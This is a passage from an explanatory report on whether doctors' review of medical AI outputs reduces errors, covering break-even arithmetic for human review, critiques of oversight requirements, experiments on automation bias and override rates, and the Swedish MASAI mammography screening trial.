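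A study of 461 real virtual visits gives Emanuel and Baker-Butler better support, because nobody had prepared the facts for the AI. The AI questioned each patient in an online chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor with access to its advice then saw the patient. Reviewers rated the AI's recommendations as optimal in 77.1% of cases and the doctors' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the complaints were simple, mainly respiratory and urinary, that the reviewers were not blinded, and that the AI made no recommendation in 21% of cases because its confidence was too low. The doctors also may not have read the AI's advice.

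Wachter also argues that doctors do more than diagnose and choose treatments. He compares them to a hotel's doorman. A manager who thinks a doorman only opens the door will replace him with an automatic door, and then discover that he also greeted guests, called taxis and kept an eye on the street. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that keeping a doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors in the United States make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe unsuitable drugs to between 15% and 35% of older people living outside institutions. These figures are evidence that doctors need help, but not that a doctor with AI makes more mistakes than AI alone, because most of the doctors they cover had no AI.

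Prasad's objection to the doorman argument is more practical. He suggests that an oncologist spends 5% of the week talking about the end of life. A nurse or a palliative care doctor could often do the consoling instead. If so, patients may always want a person, but that person wouldn't need to be the physician who approves the prescription.

In a separate essay, *Healthcare's Alignment Problem* (2026), Wachter observes that patients, clinicians, hospitals and insurers have never wanted quite the same things, and asks whose interests a medical AI will serve. An insurer's program could be highly accurate about which treatments work and still steer patients toward the cheaper ones. A doctor in charge might resist that, but perhaps not if the insurer employs them.

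### Ranji's lesson from quality measurement

Sumant Ranji, the hospital physician quoted earlier on antibiotic software, compares the debate with medicine's long effort to measure quality of care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he recalls that the researcher Avedis Donabedian divided quality into structures (such as staff and equipment), processes (what the staff do) and outcomes (what happens to the patient). Hospitals have measured processes because they are the easiest to count, but some popular measures turned out to have little to do with patients' health. For example, American hospitals once reported how often they gave pneumonia patients an antibiotic within four hours of arrival, which encouraged doctors to treat people who turned out not to have pneumonia.

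Ranji criticizes studies of AI for mostly measuring processes, such as whether the AI named the right diagnosis or followed the guideline. He cites a trial in Kenyan clinics where an AI system improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

The Kenyan result is a good reason to doubt that AI's lead in test cases will fully carry over to patients' health. With AI's help, the clinicians' care process improved, but their patients' outcomes did not. The result is a weaker reason to prefer doctors with AI to AI alone, because it doesn't show how the AI would have done without them. A hospital that insists on a doctor's signature is also measuring a process, and should have to show that the signature helps patients.

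### When a review reduces errors

Some arithmetic shows when each side could be right. Let *e* be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. Let *c* be the share of those errors that the reviewing doctor puts right, and *f* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overturns. After her review, the remaining errors are the AI mistakes she missed plus the false overrides she added:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

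The review helps only if this is less than *e*, meaning she must correct more errors, *ec*, than she adds, (1 − *e*)*f*. This happens only when *e* is greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor corrects half of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 3% of its correct outputs. Her review then reduces errors overall only if the AI is wrong more than about 5.7% of the time (0.03 / 0.53). If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, 1,000 outputs contain 100 errors. The doctor corrects 50 and adds 27, so the error rate falls to 7.7%. If the AI is wrong only 2% of the time, the same doctor corrects 10 of the 20 errors but adds 29, and the error rate rises to about 3.9%.

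Emanuel makes this point to Southwick with the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. If the doctor catches half of its errors, her review helps only if she wrongly overturns fewer than about one in 2,000 correct outputs, and few people are that careful at any task. But in the study of virtual visits, reviewers found nearly 23% of the AI's recommendations less than optimal. If "optimal" counts as correct, and the doctors started from the AI's advice, they must have made at least 13% of its optimal recommendations worse to get the results they did. It seems at least as likely that many of them never looked at the advice.

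The calculation so far counts every error the same, which is rarely accurate in medicine. If each AI error is five times as harmful as a false override, the break-even error rate becomes *f* / (5*c* + *f*), or about 1.2% with the same assumed numbers, and the doctor's review is worthwhile even for the AI that errs 2% of the time. This might be true of a program that sometimes recommends a fatal dose, if the worst a doctor can do by overriding it is delay a useful drug for an hour.

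A doctor can also reduce the number of errors but increase the total harm. In the earlier example of the 340 flagged patients, the doctor cancelled 100 unnecessary antibiotics and 20 needed ones, which halved the errors from 160 to 80. But if withholding a needed antibiotic is more than five times as harmful as giving an unneeded one, her decisions left the patients worse off overall.

The values of *c* and *f* depend on how the doctor works, as these assumed cases show:

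| Assumed reviewer | *c* | *f* | Break-even | A 10% error rate becomes | A 2% error rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor above | 50% | 3% | 5.7% | 7.7% | 3.9% |
| Accepts more of everything | 25% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.0% |
| Misses more errors but overrides as many correct outputs | 20% | 3% | 13.0% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| Distrusts the AI | 60% | 10% | 14.3% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
| Has good information that the AI lacks | 70% | 1% | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.6% |

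Automation bias lowers *c*, the share of errors the doctor corrects. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial with planted errors in which doctors with access to flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those whose advice was accurate. But a trusting doctor probably also lowers *f*, the share of correct outputs she overturns. If *c* and *f* fall in the same proportion, the break-even point stays the same and her review has less effect, down to none if she approves everything. Algorithm aversion, which the *JAMA* paper emphasizes, is more dangerous in this calculation because it raises *f*, and there are usually many more correct outputs to spoil than errors to fix.

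The last row of the table is the best case for keeping a doctor. Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former intensive care physician assistant, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* that more than once she acted because something seemed wrong, even though the scans and scores showed no change in the patient. Each time, she says, relying on the data would have led to a different outcome. Her memories illustrate *c* well but are weak evidence about *f*, since people remember the hunches that proved right. She was also not a physician, so her experience supports review by whoever is at the bedside.

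A hospital can have a doctor review only the AI's least certain outputs. Suppose the AI that is wrong 2% of the time refers the 100 least certain of every 1,000 outputs, and that these contain 12 of its 20 errors. With *c* at 50% and *f* at 3%, reviewing only those 100 leaves about 17 errors, compared with 20 if nobody reviews anything and 39 if the doctor reviews all 1,000. The doctor would also have ten times as long for each case, and if that raised *c* to 70%, about 14 errors would remain.

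Selective review can fail too, because the cases that are hard for the program may also be hard for the doctor. If *c* fell to 40% and *f* rose to 8%, her review would leave 22 errors, slightly more than no review. Selective review also doesn't catch mistakes in cases where the AI is confident. The program in the virtual visits used roughly this approach, withholding advice in a fifth of cases, so its good results support handing some cases to doctors as much as they support leaving doctors out.

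### Green's warning about false security

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks that oversight can do harm even before anyone reviews a case. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 policies and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms. Most research he reviewed suggests that people can't do so reliably: they follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often trust an algorithm more when it comes with an explanation, even a wrong one. He wrote about courts, police and welfare offices, but says much of his analysis applies outside government.

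Green argues that requiring a human then makes a flawed tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a program that predicts reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular. If the program may not change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

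The requirement also lets the people who chose the tool blame the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent man because of a false facial recognition match, both the software companies and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time.

A seller of medical software could do the same by advertising that its program outperforms doctors while instructing them in the small print to verify every output. Green's criticism also applies to the FDA's exemption for decision support, which relies on a doctor's review that may never happen. But his argument only partly applies to medicine. He objects to some police tools because he thinks they would be unjust even if accurate, and few people would say that of a program that picks the right antibiotic.

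People who want to keep the doctor can reply that reviewers fail because hospitals and designers give them an impossible job. Green himself lists some promising remedies. Designers can make people record their own judgment before they see the algorithm's, or give them information instead of a specific recommendation. Agencies can require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for each override. Recording a judgment first should raise *c*, because the doctor has something to compare with the output. Requiring reasons for overrides should lower *f*, but it may also lower *c*, since a tired doctor can avoid the paperwork by agreeing with the algorithm.

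Some evidence suggests that review can work. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors. But he doubts that training and design can solve the whole problem, because agencies usually adopt an algorithm when it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. This doubt is strongest where the reviewer has only the information the algorithm used, while a doctor who can examine the patient has a better chance of catching errors.

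Green would make an agency show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works when people try it, and then submit that evidence for public approval. He would leave a decision mostly to an algorithm if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and mostly or entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion. The program might calculate the feverish man's dose from his weight and kidney function, while he and his doctor would decide whether to admit him to hospital when he is near the end of his life.

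### Whether a person ought to answer for the decision

In an October 2026 commentary in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman argue that clinicians must take responsibility for the outcome. They accept that AI can match or exceed doctors at diagnosis from written cases and records. But they say the decision about what to do next often has no correct answer, because it depends on which risks a particular patient should accept. Guidelines reflect the people who took part in trials, and many patients have other illnesses, difficult circumstances or different goals. "Deviating from the technically correct answer is often good medicine," they write, according to UVA Research News.

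This creates a problem for one of the five tasks in the *JAMA* article, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. A study that scores decisions against the guideline will count a wise departure from it as a mistake, so it will overstate *f*. The effect is worst in written test cases, where the patient has no wishes beyond those the researchers gave him. But individual circumstances favor the doctor only as long as she is the one who finds out about them. A program can also ask the feverish man whether he wants more hospital treatment, and it may have more time to listen to his answer than a doctor with a full waiting room.

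Parsons and Rodman's argument about accountability combines two claims. The first is that a clinician who will have to answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system with nothing to lose. Researchers could test whether this leads to better decisions. It may not always do so, because doctors who fear a lawsuit also order scans their patients don't need.

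The other claim is that patients are owed a person who will answer for what happened. Error rates can't refute that, but meeting this obligation doesn't require a doctor to approve every output. Parsons and Rodman say that ownership is real only when the clinician "still reasons about the decision". The doctor who spends thirty seconds on each of 400 outputs a day can't reason much about any of them, so their argument supports giving her fewer decisions and more time for each.

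Someone can also be accountable for decisions without reviewing each one. A hospital could name a physician who sets the limits of a program, audits its results and meets the patients it harms. The Cicero Institute's model bill goes further. As Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes it, the bill would license a company to provide care through AI and state that a patient who relies on the service has a provider–patient relationship with it. A company can pay damages and lose its license, though some patients will feel that this is not the same as having a doctor who knows them.

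The choice matters most when review makes care less accurate. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, having the assumed doctor review every output adds about 19 errors per 1,000 decisions. Some patients might accept those errors in return for having a doctor consider their case. Review is much harder to justify if the hospital wants the doctor's signature only so that there will be someone to blame.

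## Experiments on doctors who work with AI

A doctor's review makes an AI's output more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she adds. Researchers can count both in an experiment because they know the right answers, but many experiments do not test the AI alone.

Doctors may catch either more or fewer of an AI's mistakes in these experiments than in ordinary practice. Those who have only a written case or a recording may miss clues that they would notice at the bedside. But they also know that they are being tested, and researchers often make the AI wrong in a third or more of the cases so that there are enough errors to count. A doctor who sees an error every few minutes has more reason to stay alert than one who sees an error once a month. None of the experiments below followed patients to see whether they recovered, and most used models that newer ones have replaced.

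### Does a doctor with AI do better than either alone?

The *JAMA* paper by Emanuel and his co-authors based its case against human review partly on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* The meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, some with doctors and others with students or paid online workers. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large difference. But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

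The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was better, the combination fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI alone. In one set of experiments, an AI was 73% accurate both at classifying pictures of birds and at spotting fake hotel reviews. People classified 81% of the birds correctly alone and 90% with the AI's help. They judged only 55% of the reviews correctly alone and 69% with help, which was still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, a doctor adds less as the AI becomes more accurate than she is, unless she has information about the patient that the AI lacks.

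The comparison with "the better of the two" is a little harsh, because the higher score in each experiment tends to include some good luck. The meta-analysis also mostly covers systems in which the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. More than 95% of the systems worked this way, and only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) found that generative AI has not changed the pattern. AI agents carry out this review and update it as new experiments appear, and by late October it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell 0.35 standard deviations short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so most of the experiments can't show whether the person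 added anything to the AI. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, but the results closely match their earlier review, which makes a serious mistake less likely.

The best-known medical example is a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023, they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who did not know which doctors had the AI scored the doctors' possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

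This result partly reflects how the doctors used an unfamiliar tool. The researchers had carefully refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, but the doctors had to write their own, and only eight of the 50 used a chatbot every week.

Doctors gained more from GPT-4 in a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 doctors decided what to do for the patients in five written cases. Access to GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The median score on these cases was 41% for doctors with GPT-4, about the same as the 42% for GPT-4 alone. But a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, later scored 89% on the same five cases, as Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a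 large language model on the reasoning tasks*. That comparison did not include doctors working with o1-preview, who might well have scored lower than the model alone.

Brodeur and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in April, also used the records of 76 real patients who had come to a Boston emergency department. The researchers asked the o1 model and two experienced physicians for possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians graded the answers and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

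| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by triage staff | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The figures are the share of cases in which the answer included the correct diagnosis or one very close to it. At triage, the AI gave such an answer for 51 patients and the better physician for 42. By admission, when the records held much more information, the gap had shrunk to two patients.

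This is good evidence that AI can reason well from messy hospital records. It is weaker evidence about doctors in practice, because the two physicians, like the AI, had only the text and could not see or question the patients. The experiment had no group of doctors working with AI, so it can't show whether a doctor's review would have improved or worsened the AI's answers. Brodeur and colleagues also point out that emergency decisions often depend on how urgently a patient needs care and where to send the patient, not on the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the study's senior authors, evidently knows what AI can do and still holds that clinicians must be responsible for the outcome.

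#### Who gives an opinion first

Goh's trial left open whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested one in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 doctors and the same kind of written cases. They instructed GPT-4 to analyze each case separately from the doctor, then list where the two agreed and disagreed and criticize each diagnosis. Some doctors saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and the others gave theirs first.

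Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. Doctors with only ordinary reference sources scored 75%, and the AI alone scored 87%. The trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the two orders, or to show that doctors with AI did as well as the AI alone. But it shows that using AI can close most of the gap between doctors' scores and the AI's, which it didn't do for Goh's doctors.

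Everett and colleagues credit the design of their tool for the improvement, since the AI alone and the unaided doctors scored about the same as in Goh's trial. Familiarity with AI may also have helped, as about 39% of their doctors already used generative AI every week, compared with 16% of Goh's. The 75% also came from doctors' first answers, before the same doctors saw the AI's opinion, so part of their improvement may have come from looking at the case twice.

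The order did matter for the final diagnosis and the next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on these than doctors who answered first. For those who answered first, seeing the AI's opinion then raised this part of the score in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

The doctor also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases where the doctor went first, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion from a language model should therefore have the model analyze the case before it receives the doctor's view.

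*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested doctors in live conversation, which is closer to practice than a written case. Thirteen Spanish family doctors questioned simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations. In about half of these, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. Doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Doctors with the assistant did not clearly outperform the assistant alone.

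The assistant helped mainly in difficult cases, and doctors did slightly worse with it in the easiest quarter of cases. This contrast is probably exaggerated, because the researchers defined a difficult case as one that unaided doctors got wrong in the same experiment. The unaided doctors also had no reference sources, which makes the assistant look better. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

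### Do doctors catch the AI's errors?

In November 2026, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues published *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* in *npj Digital Medicine*. They asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI whose advice got worse in steps. The paper calls all the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The researchers told everyone that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in earlier tests, but they had set its recommendations by hand. It was right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

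The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI recommendation in the last block was wrong, so the participants corrected 58% of these errors. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have corrected about half.

Half the participants classified each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and these first judgments stayed about as accurate throughout, so the recordings had not become harder. In the later blocks, participants' final answers were less accurate than these first judgments, so many participants must have dropped a correct judgment to follow the AI. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as a further clue that the system was broken. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 reported it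 when asked about changes in the system.

In the first block, when the AI worked well, it was right 90% of the time, but participants who could see its advice were right only 81% of the time. Their review nearly doubled the error rate, from 10% to 19%. They must have overturned between about 10% and 21% of the AI's correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one mistake.

A real malfunction would probably be subtler than a collapse to 0% within 40 recordings, and so harder for a single doctor to notice. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect one because they can look for shifts across many patients. This seems right, since a doctor who sees two heart murmurs a week would struggle to notice a rise in missed murmurs from 3% to 10%, but the rise could be plain in a month of results from a whole hospital.

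#### Deliberately wrong advice

Language models can make errors more persuasive by explaining them fluently. Bihorac's example of flawed advice comes from *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Its 44 doctors had each completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did. The researchers gave half the doctors access to suggestions without errors and planted serious mistakes in the suggestions available to the others.

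Doctors given the flawed suggestions scored nearly 12 points lower, even though they had learned about AI's faults and didn't have to use it. But no group worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment with 223 health professionals which suggests that flawed advice can be worse. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while wrong advice lowered accuracy below what the participants achieved unaided.

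A 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found an even stronger effect in mammography. They gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for 40 mammograms, and 12 of the suggestions were wrong. Sánchez (2026) reviews the results in *Augmentation or erosion?*. When the suggestion was right, radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 19.8% of the time, those with moderate experience 24.8%, and the most experienced 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions, either because they followed the AI or because they made errors of their own.

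Doctors can also fail to learn from what happens to their patients. Digital Health Insights reports on two experiments in which an AI wrongly classified imaginary patients as more or less likely to respond to a treatment. Doctors treated the patients one by one and saw who recovered, which should have revealed the mistake. They kept following the classification even when the treatment had no effect on anyone, and they did no better than members of the public had in an earlier study.

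#### Correct advice rejected

Doctors can also make the opposite mistake, a false override. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested this with 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed severe narrowing of the aortic valve. The AI flagged every severe case, some moderate ones, and no mild or normal ones. Five cardiologists working alone misdiagnosed severe narrowing about 21% of the time. With the AI's help, they read the scans faster and agreed with one another more, but their misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly. Most of the remaining errors involved patients whose valve was severely narrowed although the pressure difference across it was fairly low. The cardiologists most needed the AI in these cases but often overruled it.

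A study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays found a similar reluctance. The AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its predictions too little weight. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team ran the study, calls this "automation neglect", according to the conference report *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI's advice helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was uncertain.

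#### How often doctors reject right and wrong outputs

Some of the experiments provide enough detail to estimate both kinds of rejection. In one, a 2026 trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues titled *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. The table uses data from the group that saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation.

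| Source and task | Wrong AI outputs rejected | Correct AI outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, heart sounds | 58% (last block) | 10–21% (first block) |
| Dratsch's experiment in Sánchez, mammograms | 20%, 25% and 46%, by rising experience | About 20% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, simulated consultations | 43% | 18% |
| Spitzer and colleagues, radiology cases | 69–75% | 10–19% |

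If all errors count equally, the break-even formula implies that, at rates like these, a review would be worthwhile only if the AI were wrong in well over a tenth of cases. The true threshold may be somewhat higher, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another, and the figures for the consultations and the radiology cases don't rule this out. It may also be lower, since a doctor at the bedside has more information than a recording provides.

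Doctors who agree with a wrong AI aren't always showing automation bias. The researchers ran the assistant in the background even in consultations where doctors couldn't see it. Doctors' first diagnosis matched a wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations when they could see the suggestion, and in 19 of 47 when they couldn't. Many of the shared errors therefore came from cases that misled both the doctor and the AI.

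Seeing a wrong suggestion raised doctors' agreement with it from 40% to 57%, though a difference of that size could be chance in such a small sample. Seeing a correct one raised agreement from 64% to 82%. The doctors seem to have moved toward the assistant's suggestions about equally whether they were right or wrong, and to have improved overall only because the assistant was right more often.

### Do the remedies work?

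#### Explanations

The FDA's exemption for decision support assumes that doctors can judge a recommendation better if they can see the reasons for it. The experiments provide limited support for this assumption. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in their 2024 meta-analysis. In the 2026 update, experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people working alone, but these experiments may have differed in other ways.

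In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice when an AI is biased. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with breathing failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The biased AI lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When it also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could be due to chance. The highlighting sometimes pointed to features that had nothing to do with the illness, but most clinicians did not recognize this as a sign that the AI was unreliable.

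Written reasoning might work better than highlighted images, and the best evidence for this is the trial by Spitzer and colleagues. Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its answer. Those who saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses were barely more accurate than radiologists without AI.

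In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, seeing GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning mainly made radiologists more likely to accept correct diagnoses. They followed at least 91% of these when they saw the reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% when they saw only the answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude more broadly that the reasoning helped doctors to spot errors, but the radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses with it and between 25% and 31% without it. These rates are rough, because each format contained only four to seven wrong diagnoses and GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step.

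The ranked list of five diagnoses did worst. When its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists still chose that diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that such a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses. This is evidence against the FDA's preference for lists of options over single recommendations, although the experiment tested diagnoses, not treatments.

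In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI-generated lists of possible diagnoses for rare blood diseases helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased answers removed much of that benefit, and asking the model for further analysis didn't restore it.

#### Confidence signals

Showing doctors the AI's confidence could draw their attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Such displays made no significant difference across the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis, but a more recent trial found a benefit. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six written cases, with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 doctors trained in using AI. They planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on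 standard tests and a green, amber or red light for each piece of advice. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

The researchers based the lights on the average of ratings from three language models of different families, not on ChatGPT's own estimate of its confidence, so in effect other AIs had checked the advice before the doctor saw it. This probably explains why the lights worked better than older displays, since a model's own confidence estimate will usually be high when it makes a confident mistake. It also moved much of the checking from the doctor to software. A hospital might reasonably accept that, but it should then ask whether the software could simply have corrected the advice. The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figures, or show how doctors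 would respond if the lights were often wrong.

#### Training

Medical associations recommend courses on AI more often than any other remedy, but these courses are among the least tested. All 44 doctors in the 2025 trial of flawed advice had taken one, and the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether they would have done even worse without the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors, also had no untrained group. It compared trained doctors with and without a language model, so it measured the value of the model rather than the value of the course.

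A useful trial would randomly assign doctors to receive the training or not, then test them on both correct and incorrect AI advice. If it tested them only on incorrect advice, a course that just taught doctors to distrust AI could look successful, even though those doctors would also reject more correct advice.

#### Forming one's own view first

One remedy that Green considers promising is to ask doctors to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The heart-sound study tested this by randomly assigning half the participants to classify each recording first. This made no difference to their overall accuracy. In the last block, where every AI recommendation was wrong, participants who classified first corrected only 52% of the errors, while those who saw the AI's answer first corrected 65%.

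Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suspect that the participants doubted themselves before they doubted an AI that was supposedly 96% accurate. Participants who answered first became less confident in their own judgments as the AI got worse, although those judgments were as accurate as before. When they disagreed with the AI, either could have been wrong, but many seem to have blamed themselves. If so, feedback on how often the doctor had been right might help more than changing the order of the opinions.

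Everett and colleagues found no benefit from having doctors answer before the AI, and their doctors made better decisions about diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. With only 24 people in each group, though, the study doesn't prove that answering first does harm. Answering first may still be worthwhile because it makes doctors practise the skill they would need if the AI failed. It also leaves a record of what they would have decided alone, which a hospital needs to tell whether its doctors are correcting the AI or being corrected by it.

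#### Dividing the work

Rajpurkar proposes a version of selective review in which AI reads the cases it is confident about and doctors handle the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. In their 2026 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI did separate parts of a task, compared both with people alone and with whichever of people or AI did better alone. They caution that this is only an association. The three experiments of this kind in their 2024 analysis also suggested a gain, but were too few to establish one.

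Another approach is to combine the doctor's and the AI's assessments with a formula, so that the doctor never has to decide whether to trust the AI. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* describes a test on scans of unborn babies, half of whom lacked the band of nerve fibers that connects the two sides of the brain. Senior doctors gave each scan a confidence score, which the formula averaged with the AI's probability. The doctors alone were right 96.8% of the time, the AI alone 97% and the averaged score 98.1%. With 100 cases, that improvement is about one patient, so it may be luck.

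The formula uses what the doctor sees well, but it takes the final decision away from her. Rajpurkar's division of work goes further, because no doctor would look at the cases the AI reads with confidence. Both would conflict with the World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule.

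## Trials and records from AI used in ordinary care

Almost all studies of AI in working hospitals and clinics test the software and the clinician together, so they seldom show what the clinician's review added. The largest come from breast screening, where radiologists read mammograms (X-rays of the breast) and decide which women to recall for further tests.

### Breast screening with fewer readers

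In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the mammograms that needed only one radiologist. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

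*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the procedure and covers the first 80,033 women. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, about 92% of the total, and two read those with a score of 10. Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 or more, they first read the images unmarked and then saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.

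The table combines the final results with the detection and workload figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
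| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, with no clear rise in false alarms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, and some in situ cancers never do. Because screening can find cancers that would never have harmed anyone, the number of interval cancers matters more than the number of cancers found. Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one.

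Interval cancers fell by only about 11 cases, and the data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rise of up to 20%, so the result meets their standard. It is good evidence that AI-supported reading did not make screening much worse, but weaker evidence that it reduced interval cancers.

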